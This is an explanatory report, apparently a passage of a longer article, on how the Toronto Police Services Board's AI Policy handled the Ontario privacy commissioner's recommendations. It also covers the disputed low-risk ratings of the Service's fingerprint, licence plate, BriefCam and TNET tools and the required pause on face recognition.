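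In Recommendation 8, Kosseim asked that the people assessing the tools have clearly described roles, a mix of expertise and perspectives, and enough time and resources to do the work. She cited research showing that impact assessments usually need specialists from several parts of an institution. She also quoted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had reported that less diverse teams had more trouble reducing unintended bias, and that teams without the perspective of affected communities were worse at predicting harm to those communities.

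The Policy does not adopt recommendation 8. It doesn't require the Service to put engineers, lawyers or residents on the team that assesses an AI tool, assigns no roles within the assessment, and guarantees no time or money for it, although the Chief could still provide for all of this in the procedure. With a gunshot detector, for example, a software engineer might test how often it confuses fireworks with shots and find the error rate acceptable, while a lawyer might ask whether an alert could justify a search, and a resident might ask why the microphones were all in her part of the city. The Policy does require the Chief to consult independent experts and affected communities when writing the procedure, and to include their feedback in reports on new high-risk and moderate-risk tools. But the Service will already have chosen the risk tier by the time of those reports, so a tool its assessors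 rate as low-risk never has to go before the outside experts who might have disagreed.

### Consultation

In recommendation 13, Kosseim asked the Board to keep engaging a broad range of people and organisations, including the IPC, until it had finished the Policy. The labels do not fit this recommendation well because it concerns the Board's conduct before the vote, not the Policy's wording. The Board's consultation page lists the submissions it received and then the approval, with no further public consultation in between. An IPC spokesperson told Lorinc after the vote that staff were still reviewing the Policy. Private discussions may still have taken place during the ten weeks between Kosseim's letter and the meeting. The Board must review the Policy at least once every three years, but it has not bound itself to consult anyone when it does.

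Recommendation 14 was to require the Service to consult just as broadly on the procedure. The Board adopted this recommendation. The Policy lists the IPC first among the bodies the Chief must consult, whereas the draft named none. This could matter a good deal because Kosseim expected the procedure to settle many of the questions the draft left open. She said it would have to cover subjects including recordkeeping, human intervention, explainability, data quality and the method of assessing risk. The IPC therefore had a second chance to argue for advice that the Board had not put in the Policy, although the Chief does not have to follow it.

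The Policy does not list the general public among those the Chief must consult on the procedure, but the Toronto Police Service published a draft and took comments from 24 November to 23 December 2022. It later posted six of the responses with the respondents' permission.

Kosseim's last recommendation concerned public consultation on individual tools. The draft policy required consultation on high-risk AI, but only after deployment. She agreed that this could reveal unexpected effects and damage to public trust, but she thought the public should also have a role in the assessment. By the time residents could comment on a gunshot detector, the Service would have bought it, installed the microphones and trained its staff, and changing course would cost far more than before the purchase. Recommendation 15 was to require criteria for when to hold a consultation before deployment, because she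 did not want one for every new tool.

The Policy contains no such criteria, but a new guiding principle requires "meaningful public engagement" before the Service adopts a tool, in proportion to the risk. The Chief's report on a new high-risk or moderate-risk tool must also include feedback from consultations with the general public and affected communities. The equivalent list in the draft did not mention the general public, and it required consultations only "as appropriate" to the risks. Dropping that qualification also strengthens the IPC's position, because every such report must include the IPC's feedback.

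For these two tiers, the Board may have gone further than Kosseim asked, because it made consultation routine and she would have made it depend on criteria. But the Policy doesn't set a minimum length or form for consultation, so a brief online survey might be enough. For low-risk tools, the general principle applies, but the only specific duty is to inform the public, and the Chief has no criteria for when to consult them. The Board has therefore partly adopted Recommendation 15.

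## What happened to the advice that was not adopted

In spring 2022 a House of Commons committee studied police use of face recognition and heard from both the IPC and the Board's staff. Committee member Matthew Green asked Kosseim whether the Policy reflected her recommendations. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #18 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, she replied that the Board had not adopted all of them and that her office was still consulting with the Service on the procedure. Green then asked which important ones were missing. She passed the question to Vance Lockton, an adviser who had compared her recommendations with the Policy. He said the procedure could supply anything important that the Policy lacked. He accepted that a high-level policy might not define the risk levels closely or explain how oversight would work, but he thought it important that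 the procedure did.

Lockton's answer holds for much of the advice. The Chief could use the procedure to add a scale of harm, roles for assessors, logs of human review or criteria for consulting the public, but not to change the Policy's definitions of AI and bias. The procedure is also an odd place for a confidential channel from staff to the Board, since the Chief writes it and the channel was meant to bypass him.

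Dubi Kanengisser, the Board adviser who led the drafting, had appeared at the committee's previous meeting, on 28 April, and said he was not speaking for the Board. In his statement, recorded in the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2022), he explained why staff rejected calls to ban police from using biometrics, or even all AI. Neither ban was among Kosseim's 15 recommendations. Staff thought a ban would not weigh the benefits fairly against the risks. A high-risk rating let the Service argue for a tool if it could show a real need, accuracy, fairness and a plan to limit the harm.

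Others doubted that either the Service or the Board could judge these risks and wanted the Board to set up an expert panel. Kanengisser agreed that a panel was needed but thought it should be provincial, to save money and keep decisions consistent across Ontario. He said staff were exploring the idea with other boards and the IPC. Unlike the independent reviews the Board can already commission, a standing panel could also have checked the low risk ratings.

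### The Service's procedure

On 9 May 2022 the Service's chief information officer, Colin Stairs, told the committee that the procedure would have its own public consultation (openparliament.ca, 2022). The Service published a draft that November and later posted responses, two of which describe the draft in some detail.

Under the draft, an idea for a tool would first be submitted on a form and screened for AI. An Artificial Intelligence Technology Committee would then decide whether the tool was "sensitive", meaning that it could affect rights or privacy, or contribute to marginalization or discrimination. Testing and consultation would come next, followed by a privacy impact assessment and a separate AI assessment of the tool's workings, data, biases and security. The committee would evaluate the results before the proposal went to the Board.

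Brandusescu, Jones, Linder and colleagues (2022), in *Feedback on Artificial Intelligence Procedures*, called this committee "not fit for purpose". All its members would work for the Service, and it would write its own mandate and decide whether to involve outside experts or affected communities. The draft partly met Kosseim's request for clear roles and mixed expertise. It made one manager responsible for the AI assessment and another for the privacy assessment, and gave the Service's lawyers a seat on the committee, but it did not guarantee a seat to anyone outside the police.

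To show what could go wrong, Brandusescu and colleagues described how Clearview's software might pass review. The officer filling in the form would know little beyond the company's sales pitch. The committee could not compel the company to reveal more, and might accept its claim that the photographs were "publicly available". The software could then do well in a technical test, because a tool built on illegally collected images may still identify the right person. If the privacy assessment also relied on the company's account, the Board would receive a favourable recommendation and could not see how the committee had reached it.

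This scenario requires a failure at every stage, and it overlooks the Policy's requirement that a report to the Board on a high-risk tool include the IPC's feedback. The IPC was already familiar with Clearview. The scenario is more convincing for an unfamiliar product, especially one that the committee rates as low-risk and so never sends to the Board for approval. Brandusescu and colleagues wanted the assessments to start at the first screening, when the findings could still affect the rating.

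They also found the draft weak on audits. The Policy requires audits, but the draft said only that a review "could include" independent ones. Another clause let the Service leave a "covert" product and its vendor off the public list. The Policy's rule for that list has no such exception, although the Policy's transparency principle allows some secrecy to protect investigative techniques.

Saulnier and Konikoff (2022), in *Toronto Police Service Seeks Input on Artificial Intelligence Procedures*, liked the draft better, finding it clear, concise and practical. But they too objected to the clause on covert products, pointing out that Canadian scandals over police technology, including Clearview, had centred on secret use. They suggested that Board members might join the committee to help judge such cases. They were also surprised that no step required a lawyer to check whether a tool was legal.

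The Service finished the procedure. The Toronto Police Service Board's *Police Board to hold Hybrid Meeting on Friday May 31, 2024* (2024) announced a report from the Chief on the completion of Procedure 17-14, "Artificial Intelligence". A list of procedures from the Toronto Police Service (2026) dates it 25 June 2024. Yet in June 2026 the Service's AI page still described the procedure as under development. The page included comments on the 2022 draft but not the finished text, which the Policy requires the Service to post along with a detailed risk assessment tool. Residents could not tell from the page whether the committee had gained outside members or whether the procedure supplied what Lockton had expected.

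The 2026 list also includes a procedure called "Anonymous Reporting of Discreditable Conduct", dated March 2024. An officer might be able to use it to report an unapproved AI tool. But Kosseim had asked for a channel to the Board, and because this procedure is the Service's own, reports may go only to the Service.

### Four tools rated as low risk

Before it had finished the procedure, the Service rated the AI it was already using. Its inventory for the Board's meeting of 11 January 2024 listed five systems. The Service rated the face recognition system that searches its arrest photographs high-risk. It rated the other four low-risk: a fingerprint matching system, separate licence plate readers for police cars and for parking enforcement, and BriefCam, which searches video recordings.

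The day before the meeting, Kosseim wrote to the Board that none of the four tools could reasonably count as low-risk under the Board's own Policy. Her letter, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Update on the Implementation of the Board's Policy* (2024), cited two of the Policy's criteria for high risk. All four tools could help identify people for arrest, detention or questioning, and the fingerprint system also appeared to link biometrics to personal information.

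The fingerprint system is the clearest case. The Toronto Police Service says it compares prints found at a crime scene with a database of known offenders. A fixed algorithm picks out possible matches, and a specially trained examiner then compares them by hand. The search is meant to identify who left the print by linking it to a person in police records, which may well lead to an arrest or at least questioning. The Policy defines biometrics as measurements of physical or behavioural features that could identify someone, and a fingerprint fits that definition.

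A tool needs to meet only one criterion to be high-risk, and this system meets at least two. It may meet others. Crime scene prints are often smudged or incomplete, which might count as poor data, and the Service's description does not make clear whether the algorithm is fully explainable. The system does not suggest where to send officers, so that criterion does not apply. The low tier covers "administrative decisions", and identifying a suspect is not one of them.

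The examiner is a safeguard, but the Policy does not allow human review to lower a tool from high risk to low. For example, the Service rates face recognition as high-risk even though that system also uses a fixed algorithm to compare evidence with police records and a trained analyst checks its results. Kanengisser told the parliamentary committee in 2022 that anything using face recognition "or other biometrics" was high-risk. By January 2024 he was the Board's Executive Director, and he presented the report containing the inventory.

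One could reasonably argue that fingerprints are less risky than faces, because police have long experience with them and cannot collect them from a crowd with a camera. The Service could have made this argument if the Board had adopted Kosseim's harm-based method, but the Board's lists do not allow for it.

The licence plate readers are a little harder to classify, because a plate identifies a car and not its driver. But a tool qualifies under the Policy if it "could be used to assist" in identifying someone for arrest, detention or questioning, so both readers and BriefCam probably qualify. The reader on police cars checks plates against lists of stolen vehicles, missing persons and AMBER alerts (public alerts about abducted children) and notifies the officer of a possible match. According to the Service, it does not keep plates that don't match. If it flags a stolen car, the officer will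 probably stop it and question the driver. The parking version also looks for stolen vehicles. BriefCam helps investigators find particular objects or plates in long recordings, and one of those plates could lead to a suspect.

A high-risk rating would have made the four tools subject to section 19, including its requirement of a pause within three months. Pausing fingerprint searches could hold up many investigations. That may have been a reason to prefer a low rating, although no direct evidence shows that it influenced the Service. Kosseim asked the Board to have the Service either change the ratings and comply with section 19, or assess the tools again and report back.

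The Service did not change the ratings, and in June 2026 its page still listed all four as low-risk. The page described BriefCam as in testing and the reader on police cars as a pilot, although Kosseim had written in January 2024 that the Service was using both.

By then the Service had added another low-risk tool, TNET, which it was testing on its non-emergency phone line. TNET gathers information from callers and can give them advice or direct them to another agency, online reporting or an operator. It does not answer 911 calls, but it transfers a caller to 911 if it detects an emergency.

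The low rating is doubtful here too. The Policy forbids tools that lead to "consequential action" without a qualified person first evaluating the recommendation. If a frightened caller describes a threat vaguely, TNET may direct her to an online form without an operator reviewing that choice. The Policy may therefore forbid TNET, depending on whether redirecting a caller counts as consequential and whether the Service has human checks it has not described. The Service should address this in more detail than the short description it must publish for a low-risk tool.

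### Face recognition and the required pause

Nobody disputed the high rating for face recognition, but there was disagreement over what the Service had to do next. Two trained analysts use the system, NEC's NeoFace Reveal, and review possible matches before passing them to an investigator, who must then find other evidence. The Service says it documents all results and discloses the system's use to prosecutors.

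Stairs had testified in 2022 that the Service used face recognition only in major cases, never ran photographs of protesters through it, and did not treat a match as proof of identity. He acknowledged that photographs often capture less detail in darker faces. To counter this, the Service ignored matches below a minimum score. This removes weak matches, but testing would be needed to show whether the remaining ones are equally accurate for everyone.

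Kosseim feared that the Board would finish its review on 11 January without considering her office's forthcoming guidance on face recognition and mugshot databases. She had sent the Board and the Service a draft in spring 2023, and they had commented on it. She now sent them the final text ahead of publication. It advised police forces already running such systems to:

- complete a privacy impact assessment and publish at least a summary;
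- consult communities that discrimination and over-policing affect most;
- use the system for leads on people reasonably suspected of serious offences;
- test the whole system for bias and inaccuracy, and document the results;
- review the photographs every year and delete those that reflect or may facilitate unlawful, excessive or discriminatory policing.

Deleting photographs would address a problem that reviewing each match cannot solve. The Service had about 1.5 million mugshots in May 2019. Courts or prosecutors had stayed or withdrawn 68% of charges in Ontario in 2018–19, and the Ontario Human Rights Commission had found that Toronto police charged Black people at a disproportionately high rate. Kosseim thought tens or even hundreds of thousands of the photographs could conceivably show people who had never been convicted and faced no charges. A more exact estimate can't be drawn from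 the 68% figure, because it counts charges across the province and one person may face several. She agreed with the Commission that the Service should delete photographs from cases that ended without a conviction, and suggested doing so after a short period, such as a year.

The Ontario Human Rights Commission wrote to the Board on the same day about section 19. In *Approval of high-risk technologies under the Toronto Police Services Board's Policy* (2024), Chief Commissioner Patricia DeGuire said it was unclear whether the inventory was meant to be the report that section 19 requires. If so, she said, it included too little about a pause, an evaluation of harms or a plan to reduce them. The Commission knew of no public assessment of the system and no planned pause.

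The Service could have started this process much earlier. Section 19 requires the Chief to report on an existing high-risk tool "as soon as it is identified". In April 2022, Stairs told Parliament that the Service was using face recognition, and Kanengisser told the same meeting that the Policy treated it as high-risk. The Board received the inventory more than 20 months later.

The Toronto Police Services Board amended the Policy on 11 January but left section 19 in place. The Service's page does not mention a pause or any approval to continue using NeoFace, though either could have happened. The minutes of the meeting, listed on the Board's website, may record any decision on the pause or the disputed ratings.

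### A narrower definition of AI

The amendment removed the clause that counted any product requiring a privacy impact assessment as AI. According to the Toronto Police Services Board, the search for existing tools had found no relevant application that was covered by this clause but not by the core definition. Kosseim had criticised the clause in 2021.

In her 2024 letter, the commissioner did not ask the Board to keep it, but she wanted safeguards. She advised the Service to document how it decided that a product was not AI, and to publish details of technology that affects privacy, whether or not it uses AI. She also wanted regular checks on products that originally contained no AI, because a software update could add it without users fully realising.

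A records database might gain a feature that ranks people by their supposed links to a crime. The Policy would treat the updated database as new AI technology and require a risk assessment, but someone would first have to notice the change. Kosseim wanted a check for such changes, but the Board did not add one. The Policy's regular reviews cover only tools already classified as AI.

### Reports and reviews since 2024

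The Service may have meant the January 2024 inventory to serve as the risk analysis of existing AI that was due by December 2024. The Service's page has no later analysis and does not explain why the four disputed tools are low-risk.

The page also lacks the Chief's reports to the Board. These belong in the entry for a high-risk tool, but the NeoFace entry, which describes the system, its users and its safeguards, does not include them. Either the Chief never submitted the report that section 19 requires, or the Service has not posted it with the entry. The January 2024 report does not meet that requirement because it came from the Board's Executive Director, not the Chief.

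The Toronto Police Services Board was due to complete the first of its three-yearly reviews of the Policy by February 2025. In August 2026, the review date on the Board's copy was still blank, and the text still cited the Police Services Act, which the Community Safety and Policing Act had replaced in 2024. Both details suggest that the Board had not carried out the review, though it may have done so without updating the page. A review would be an obvious time to settle the disputed ratings, because the Policy requires the Board to consider whether changes could reduce misclassification.

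### Other police boards and provincial rules

Other Ontario police boards have since written their own AI policies. The York Regional Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* dates from February 2026, and the Hamilton Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Policy* took effect in July 2026. London's board also approved rules, which Global News reported were meant to align the use of AI with legal obligations, privacy protection and public trust.

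At least one of these boards seems to have borrowed Toronto's approach to defining AI. Like Toronto's Policy, the Durham Regional Police Service Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts its definition with "goods and services, including software and electronic devices" and refers to information and analytical models. But it has "public information" where Toronto's has "information about members of the public". Someone could read Durham's phrase as excluding confidential police records, which are among the most sensitive data a police AI system might use.

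Peel's board put more work into consultation, holding a three-part series on AI in policing between September and November 2025. According to the Peel Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence in Policing*, the results will inform both the board's policy and the police force's directive on daily practice, training and supervision. In Toronto, the public commented on the procedure only after the Toronto board had approved the Policy.

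Kanengisser warned Parliament in 2022 that without a legal framework Canadians would face "an inconsistent patchwork of policies", and he asked the federal and provincial governments to help create that framework. At the committee's next meeting Daniel Therrien, then the federal privacy commissioner, called for legislation to define when police could and could not use face recognition, but he opposed a complete ban. Saulnier and Konikoff also saw a danger in the lack of national or provincial guidelines.

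Provincial rules could settle the dispute over fingerprint matching for every police force in Ontario. As long as each board writes its own policy, one force may have to seek approval for a system that another can use after rating it low-risk.
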